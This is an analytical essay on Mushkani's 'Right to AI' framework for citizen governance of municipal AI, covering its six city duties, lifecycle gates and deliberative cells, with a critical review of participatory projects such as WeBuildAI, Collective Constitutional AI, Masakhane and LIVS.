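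Some of the tools these institutions need are not ready. "The Right to AI" says that methods for explaining models to non-experts are at an early stage, and that researchers still need reliable ways to check data from communities and to combine conflicting views in a traceable way. It leaves the question of who pays to future research.

### What citizens decide and what experts decide

Critics object that citizens lack the expertise to govern AI. In the May 2025 revision, Mushkani and colleagues added the reply that citizen control could take a hybrid form in fields such as health care and aviation, where mistakes can kill. Communities would shape the values and objectives, while specialists would guide the technical parameters. Communities would also decide when and how specialists contribute.

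This answers the crude version of the objection, in which passengers vote on an autopilot's settings, but it works less well where a technical parameter contains a value judgment. A hospital's triage model, for example, needs a threshold for marking patients as urgent. If engineers lower it, the model misses fewer emergencies but sends more patients who could have waited to the front of the queue. Engineers can estimate both effects, but they have no special authority on how many longer waits are acceptable to avoid one missed emergency.

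The hybrid therefore needs a rule that specialists must report such choices to the public body, along with the likely consequences of each option. Otherwise specialists will make them by default, because a community cannot claim a decision it doesn't know about. In the thesis, Mushkani supplies part of this rule by requiring records of how a city chose its system's objectives and thresholds.

### The 2026 version for city governments

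In the thesis, Mushkani also strengthens the definition of the Right to AI to include "institutional power" over the systems that shape people's lives, with "the authority to contest, revise, and decommission" them. This is much clearer than the 2025 wording, because the authority to take a system out of service is a power in Hohfeld's sense.

Mushkani divides the right into six requirements and gives city governments a duty for each. The heatmap entries below are illustrations.

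| Requirement | The city's duty | Example for the heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell residents when AI shapes decisions about public space, and publish its permitted and forbidden uses | A public register explains that the map ranks sidewalks for repair |
| Participation as power | Involve residents in setting the agenda, name who decides at each stage and fund the process | Residents help choose the criteria before the borough seeks a vendor |
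| Collective data stewardship | Obtain data legitimately and prevent exploitative reuse | A board controls further use of residents' street ratings |
| Documentation and audit | Keep records that allow independent review, and guarantee access for auditors | Auditors can inspect test results and changes between versions |
| Contestation and recourse | Let people challenge outputs and uses, with remedies that include suspension | A resident can demand a review of a street's score |
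| Pluralistic representation | Report differences that an average would hide | The map shows wheelchair users' ratings separately |

The duties apply throughout a system's life, which Mushkani divides into five stages. Mushkani, Berard and three colleagues first proposed these stages in *Co-Producing AI*, a paper for the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). In co-framing, residents and officials agree on the problem and on what the system must not do. In co-design, they choose the data and methods. In co-implementation, developers build and test the system while residents' representatives review the errors. Co-deployment starts with a limited pilot, public notice and a way to complain. In co-maintenance, the city periodically reviews the system and decides whether to renew, change or retire it.

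Each stage ends at a gate, where the city needs certain documents to continue and where specified problems justify a pause. The heatmap could fail at the first gate because it uses a single inclusivity score, and Mushkani lists the collapse of contested values into a single metric as a reason to pause. The borough would have to justify the score or show access and comfort separately. At later gates, reasons to pause include a model that nobody can audit independently, use outside the approved scope, and a cluster of complaints that points to systematic harm.

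The evidence for the five stages is fairly thin. It comes from 76 publications and four three-hour workshops in Montréal in 2024. The 20 participants were nine researchers, six industry practitioners and five civil-society advocates, with no group of ordinary residents. This is awkward for a method that asks affected people to help frame the problem. Mushkani acknowledges the gap and describes the result as a design hypothesis that needs field testing.

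### Contracts and the power to pause

Cities buy many of their AI systems, so Mushkani's scheme relies on contracts for much of its enforcement. A city should not buy a system that it cannot inspect, audit or review again. The contract should state which decisions the system may and may not inform, give independent auditors access to documents and logs, and extend review to important suppliers. It should also fix a schedule and prices for updates, audits and retraining, which would stop a vendor from charging whatever it likes once the city depends on the product. Other clauses set out when the city may pause the system, return to an earlier version or retire it.

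Mushkani adds a rule against using an evaluation tool to punish people without separate authorisation and due process. For instance, the borough could not give inspectors the heatmap to decide where to issue fines. Using the system for a new purpose or population would also require new approval.

A "deliberative cell", a standing body of 12 to 18 people, would provide public oversight. The city would select most members by stratified sampling, so that the group matches the population on chosen characteristics, and reserve a few seats for stakeholders. The cell would meet about four times a year, and its members would receive pay, childcare and translation. City staff would advise the cell but not vote.

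The cell's power is less clear. Mushkani says it should be able to block a project during co-framing, for example if the charter does not restrict forbidden uses. During a pilot, however, it can only recommend suspension. In the general oversight design it also recommends pauses, revisions and decommissioning, while a committee of the elected council authorises high-impact systems. The cell holds citizen power on Arnstein's scale only where it can block a project, so the "pause authority" described in the plan does not qualify if the cell can only recommend a pause.

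The minimal version for cities leaves out the cell. It consists of public disclosure, a project charter, a register of the values at stake, technical documentation, a complaints procedure and scheduled reviews. A city could adopt all of these and claim to honour the Right to AI without giving residents the authority to stop anything, even though the thesis's own definition requires that authority. One fix would be to let the cell suspend a system until the council committee voted in public on whether to resume it. Elected politicians would keep the final decision, but the city would have to stop the system in the meantime if the cell voted to suspend it.

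### Costs and risks

Mushkani answers the objection that participation costs too much by pointing out that cities already pay for public consultation on physical infrastructure, and argues that a harmful system also leads to repair costs and lost trust. These points are reasonable, but the thesis has no cost estimates to show whether a small city could afford the full scheme. The scheme's requirements do rise with the stakes. A low-impact internal tool would need documentation and periodic review, while a system that materially influences how a city allocates resources, as the heatmap does, would need every checkpoint and enforceable recourse. Systems close to law enforcement would need special authorisation, and a city might ban them.

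Organised interests could also capture a deliberative cell, or its members could tire and stop attending. Mushkani proposes rotation, term limits, conflict-of-interest rules, independent facilitators and a log that records disagreements so that members don't have to pretend to agree. These protections are standard and probably worthwhile, but they add to the staff and money the scheme needs. Procurement law and vendors' intellectual-property claims could limit the powers a city can write into its contracts.

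Mushkani warns of "hollow implementation", in which a city completes every assessment, workshop and audit without changing what the system does. To guard against this, Mushkani proposes attaching each document to a decision, an accountable office and a remedy. Nobody has yet evaluated the framework through a full municipal cycle of purchase, deployment, complaints, updates and retirement. Mushkani wants such an evaluation to check whether documented harm or disagreement changes a contract, a budget or the way a city uses its system.

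## What the participatory projects show

Mushkani and colleagues review nine participatory AI projects to find out whether participation can change how AI is designed. They list each project's purpose, method, participants, field and results, but not who made the final decision. The table below includes this because it is the most important fact for a claim about power. Mushkani and all three co-authors also worked on one of the nine projects, a collection of Montréal residents' preferences about public spaces that Nayak, Mushkani and colleagues describe in *MID-Space*.

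| Project | Who took part | What they decided or contributed | Who kept the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 US adults | Proposed and voted on rules for a language model | Anthropic |
| PRISM | 1,500 people from many countries | Rated language models' answers | The researchers |
| MID-Space | 16 annotators found through 12 community organisations | Chose between images of public spaces | The researchers |
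| Agro-pastoral modelling | Farmers and modellers in Zimbabwe | Shaped a simulation of local land use | Shared by a community organisation and outside modellers |
| Trustworthy AI in healthcare | Experts from several fields, working with the developers | Looked for risks in an early design | The developers |
| Project Dorian | Aid workers and data scientists | Gave feedback on a tool for crisis logistics | Not stated by Mushkani and colleagues |
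| WeBuildAI | People who give, carry, receive and manage donated food | Set priorities for choosing recipients | The food charity |
| African-language translation | Speakers, linguists and researchers | Gathered data, built models and judged translations | The participants |
| Māori data sovereignty | Māori organisations and language community | Set terms for using their data | Māori organisations |

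Participants had the final say in the African-language and Māori projects and shared it in the Zimbabwean one. In all three, they were building something of their own or looking after their own data. None of the projects is known to have given citizens control over a system that somebody else owned, which is the kind of control the loan applicant would need.

### Where the published table goes wrong

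"The Right to AI" misidentifies the participants in two projects. Mushkani and colleagues list those in Collective Constitutional AI as AI researchers, end-users and ethicists, although Anthropic aimed to consult the general public. They list civic groups and public officials for WeBuildAI, but elsewhere in the paper they correctly name donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff. Both mistakes remain in the thesis.

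The healthcare entry matters more because it overstates a result. The 2025 table gives the outcome as "Reduced diagnostic bias, enhanced trust". In their 2021 paper on the project, Roberto Zicari and colleagues describe the early design of a tool for explaining how a neural network classifies skin lesions. They investigated problems that might arise when clinicians used it, so they could not yet have measured any reduction in biased diagnoses. In the thesis, Mushkani changes the outcome to identifying bias risks and improving accountability, which is much closer to what happened.

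Mushkani also drops Project Dorian without explanation, leaving eight cases. The earlier table credited it with speeding up the allocation of resources in humanitarian crises. The Māori entry is also more modest, replacing "community-led tech development" with principles for using data and sharing benefits. It cites a 2016 book of essays on Indigenous peoples' control of data, edited by Tahu Kukutai and John Taylor, rather than a report on a language project. Most of these changes weaken the claims, and the thesis is the better guide to the cases.

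### WeBuildAI

The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue sends volunteers to collect surplus food and deliver it to organisations that feed people. Someone has to choose a recipient for each donation, and the nearest organisation may not be the one that needs it most. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues asked the people involved to help design an algorithm to make this choice.

Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance and local poverty, and the researchers used the answers to build a model of each person's priorities. Participants could also state their rules directly, and they chose whichever of the two versions represented them better. When a new donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients, and each ranking counts as that participant's vote. A Borda count combines the rankings. With three possible recipients,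 for example, each ranking gives two points to the first, one to the second and none to the last, and the recipient with the most points comes top. The participants also decided how much each group's vote should count, and gave the charity's staff the largest share.

The researchers then tested the algorithm on past donations. Mushkani and colleagues report that, compared with the human decision-makers, it gave more priority to organisations serving places with higher poverty, lower incomes and limited access to food. Participants also said they trusted and understood the process better.

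This goes further than a survey, because people's priorities entered the algorithm without anyone interpreting them first. But a replay of old donations cannot show whether the charity would follow the recommendations for years, or what it would do if it disliked them. The participants also had no power to make the charity use the algorithm.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles for judging which of two answers is better. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, to let the public write one. They recruited about 1,000 US adults, a sample meant to be broadly representative in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an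 average of about 38 votes each.

The organisers removed unsuitable and duplicate statements, kept those with enough support across different opinion groups, and rewrote them as instructions for training. A statement that AI should not do something became an instruction to choose the answer that did it least. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own.

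In a 2024 paper, Saffron Huang and colleagues compared a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on the company's. The first model showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. When users raised contentious topics, it tended to reframe them positively, while the other model might refuse to respond.

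This is among the best-controlled results in the nine cases, but the comparison is between two lists of principles. Anthropic's staff could in theory have written the public's list, and the model would have learned the same things from it. The experiment therefore supports asking the public what it wants, but doesn't test whether the public should be able to overrule the company. The public's contribution did affect a product, though Anthropic chose which part to use. The company later added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, which was released in March 2024.

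### Masakhane and the Māori example

Masakhane is a network of researchers and language speakers who work on language technology for African languages. Commercial translation systems had neglected most of these languages, partly because little translated text was available. Wilhelmina Nekoto and colleagues described the network's approach in a 2020 paper, *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*. Speakers without formal training in the field worked alongside linguists and engineers to collect texts, train models and judge the translations. They produced benchmarks for more than 30 languages and human evaluations for about a third of those languages.

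Participation here produced systems that might not otherwise have existed. The network continued its work, and in 2021 its members published MasakhaNER, a dataset for recognising names of people, places and organisations in ten African languages. The participants ran the research but were still subject to other people's property rights. Many early models were trained on JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses texts that later became unavailable because of copyright.

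The opposite problem arises when the network gives its work away. Mushkani and colleagues say that outsiders have repackaged some community work on African-language translation as commercial assets. This is difficult to prevent because anyone can copy openly published data.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, asked people to read phrases aloud and collected roughly 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. It declined to give the recordings to outside companies and wrote a licence intended to keep the benefits with Māori. Te Hiku could refuse because it held the recordings, and a data trust would need the same leverage. This is probably the clearest example of citizen power connected with the nine cases, but most people affected by AI have nothing comparable to withhold.

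### LIVS: what residents want from a street

The authors' larger project, *LIVS* (Local Intersectional Visual Spaces; Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), tried to make an image generator reflect the priorities of Montréal residents. Planners can use image generators to picture a redesigned street or park. The team contacted 100 community organisations and worked with 30 of them over two years. LIVS appears to use the same annotation drive as MID-Space, with more annotators and further cleaning of the data.

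In six workshops, 28 participants looked at pictures of existing public spaces and described their reactions, which produced 634 concepts. The team merged these into 35 criteria, which participants then ranked and refined until six remained: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Residents found it tiring to judge all six criteria at once, so the researchers showed only three for each pair of images.

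Eighteen people did the main work of comparing images, moving a slider for each criterion towards the image they preferred or leaving it in the middle. The final dataset has 37,710 comparisons across 13,462 images. The 30 organisations made the project broader than a typical annotation job, but the preferences in the data come from those 18 people.

The researchers used these comparisons for preference tuning, which adjusted the image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to make images like the preferred one in each pair more likely. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization, needs a single winner for each pair. If someone preferred the left image for safety and comfort but the right one for inclusivity, the left image won two to one and the preference about inclusivity was dropped. Neutral answers did not count in training.

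The project is about pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI respond to several sets of values instead of one average. But Mushkani and colleagues collected people's separate judgments and then averaged away much of the disagreement. They acknowledge this and call for methods that can use the separate criteria directly.

In a final workshop, residents compared images from the tuned and original models.

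| Judgment | Number | Share of all judgments | Share without neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the tuned model | 700 | 33.3% | 70% |
| Preferred the original | 300 | 14.3% | 30% |
| Neutral | 1,100 | 52.4% | Excluded |

When people had a preference, they chose the tuned model's image 70% of the time, so the training moved the images in the intended direction. But more than half the time they favoured neither image, so they preferred the tuned model's in only a third of all judgments. Both figures matter in deciding whether the tuning was worth the effort.

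A neutral answer could mean that both images were good, that both were bad or that the difference was too small to see. Neutral answers were more common for inclusivity and diversity, which are hard to judge from a picture. The tuned model often drew clearer paths and more seating but did not reliably draw ramps, tactile paving or multilingual signs. In one example, the researchers asked for a shopping mall with ramps, and a version tuned specifically for accessibility added more stairs.

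Most participants leaned towards the tuned model, but two who joined after the early workshops showed no clear preference. Mushkani and colleagues suggest that involvement in the workshops may affect how people perceive the improvement. People who helped define the criteria may also have been readier to see success. Two people are too few to tell, but a test with residents who had no part in the project would help.

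### Reconciling the counts

The conference paper reports 2,200 judgments in the test, but its three results add up to 2,100. The percentages above are based on 2,100, the total Mushkani uses in the thesis.

The thesis also gives two figures for the size of the dataset, more than 100,000 pairwise comparisons in the methods chapter and 37,710 in the chapter on LIVS. The larger figure counts each criterion separately, since 37,710 pairs with three criteria each make 113,130 possible judgments. People did not have to rate all three, so that total is better understood as a maximum. Nayak and colleagues report an average of two ratings per pair in MID-Space, after excluding the 13,266 annotations, out of 42,131, in which people marked no criterion.

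The conference paper used 35,510 comparisons for training and 2,200 for testing. These add up to 37,710, so the headline figure seems to include the test comparisons. But the thesis reduces the test set to 2,100 and still gives 37,710, which it describes as the number of usable pairs left after cleaning. The difference is too small to affect the findings.

### Street Review: from 12 people to a whole city

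In Street Review, the other Montréal project in the thesis, participants judged existing streets. Mushkani and Koseki interviewed 28 residents and grouped their descriptions into accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. Twelve participants then rated 20 streets from 1 to 4 on each criterion. They first worked alone, then discussed the streets in three small groups and agreed on group scores.

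Agreement was higher for the group scores on all four criteria, and higher for aesthetics than for inclusivity. Discussion may have helped people notice things they had missed. A wheelchair user, for example, can point out a kerb that others had overlooked. But a group score smooths out individual differences even if nobody changes their mind. Mushkani notes that agreement may come from compromise, fatigue or silence as well as from good reasons. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed private ratings after the discussions and a comparison group that rated the streets twice without discussion.

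In a separate exercise, 17 people ranked seven street images on 12 criteria. They showed almost no agreement about which streets were inclusive or practical. This supports Mushkani's objection to a single inclusivity score.

The researchers next trained a model on the residents' ratings and used it to score about 45,000 street images. The model accounted for 89% of the variation in the ratings on test data, but the test covered only about nine locations, 15% of the 60 that residents had rated. Nobody rated the 45,000 images independently. The model also gives separate scores for six identity groups, although only 12 people supplied the ratings and some belonged to more than one group. Its citywide maps are useful for deciding where to look, but Mushkani says they should not serve as decision rules.

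In both projects, residents supplied the concepts and judgments. Mushkani acknowledges that the researchers decided how to build the models, extend the results and make the final analysis. Residents influenced the criteria, but they were helping with research rather than governing a system that the city was using. On Arnstein's ladder, this is closer to consultation than to citizen control.

### Early involvement, resources and conflict

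Mushkani and colleagues conclude that people should join a project before the important choices become hard to reverse. WeBuildAI and LIVS support this, because participants influenced the values that would guide the systems. Mushkani and colleagues cite PRISM for this point, but it is a weaker example because its participants rated answers from language models that developers had already built.

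Participation also needs money and time. For LIVS, the researchers paid participants, ran 11 workshops and built an accessible website. Each batch of 750 comparisons took an annotator an estimated four hours. Communities that rely on outside funding may have to accept the funder's priorities.

The cases provide less evidence about how to resolve conflict. PRISM documented disagreements between people from different cultures, but documenting them doesn't settle what a model should do. WeBuildAI used a vote, and LIVS used a majority rule that discarded minority preferences within each comparison. "The Right to AI" says that MID-Space used mediation to address conflicting priorities, but Nayak and colleagues report that some annotations contained contradictory preferences and that accounting for them required better training methods.

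### Participation-washing and co-optation

Tokenism can also make a decision look legitimate. Mona Sloane and colleagues called this "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, first presented in 2020. They distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label images participate in a system by doing work it depends on, but this gives them no say over what it does.

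By this standard, LIVS combined work with consultation. The annotators were paid and the workshops gave them some influence, so calling the project exploitative would be unfair. But more annotation would have produced a larger dataset without giving anyone more power. Sloane and colleagues also warned against the field's preference for methods that scale regardless of context. Street Review shows the appeal of such methods, since it extends the judgments of 12 people to an entire city.

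Abeba Birhane and colleagues argued in *Power to the People?* (2022) that participatory AI lacked a clear account of what meaningful participation involves and who should benefit from it. They also warned of co-optation, in which a powerful organisation takes over a community's effort for its own purposes. Two of their three case studies were Masakhane and Māori data rights, so these examples had already served as evidence of both the promise and the risks of participation.

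Mushkani and colleagues cite both critiques and accept much of them. They warn that companies may use local involvement for publicity or profit, and that inviting more people does not necessarily deepen their involvement. They propose giving participants real decision-making power early, which would address participation-washing, but most of their own examples do not do this.

### What the cases can prove

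The nine projects are good evidence that people without technical training can contribute to AI by stating priorities, noticing missing features, producing data and evaluating results. This weakens the objection that AI is too complicated for the public, at least for these tasks. The projects provide less evidence about whether an assembly could oversee a hospital's triage model for ten years.

The cases cannot show how often participation works. In discussing the projects, Mushkani and colleagues do not explain how they chose them, and projects that produced something are more likely to be published. They say early and sustained involvement was a consistent factor in success, but to establish that, they would also need to look at failures, some of which may have involved people just as early.

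Some projects included comparisons. Lee and colleagues compared an algorithm with past human choices, Huang and colleagues compared two constitutions, and the LIVS team compared two image generators. These comparisons concern the systems' outputs. None of the projects compared citizens who can make binding decisions with citizens who can only advise, or with a competent regulator.

A city with several boroughs could run such a test. Residents' assemblies in some boroughs would have the power to suspend an AI system, while similar assemblies in others could only advise. The assemblies would need the same budget and access to experts, or the city could mistake the effect of better funding for the effect of power. Researchers could then compare how quickly each borough corrected errors, how the system treated minorities and whether residents kept taking part.
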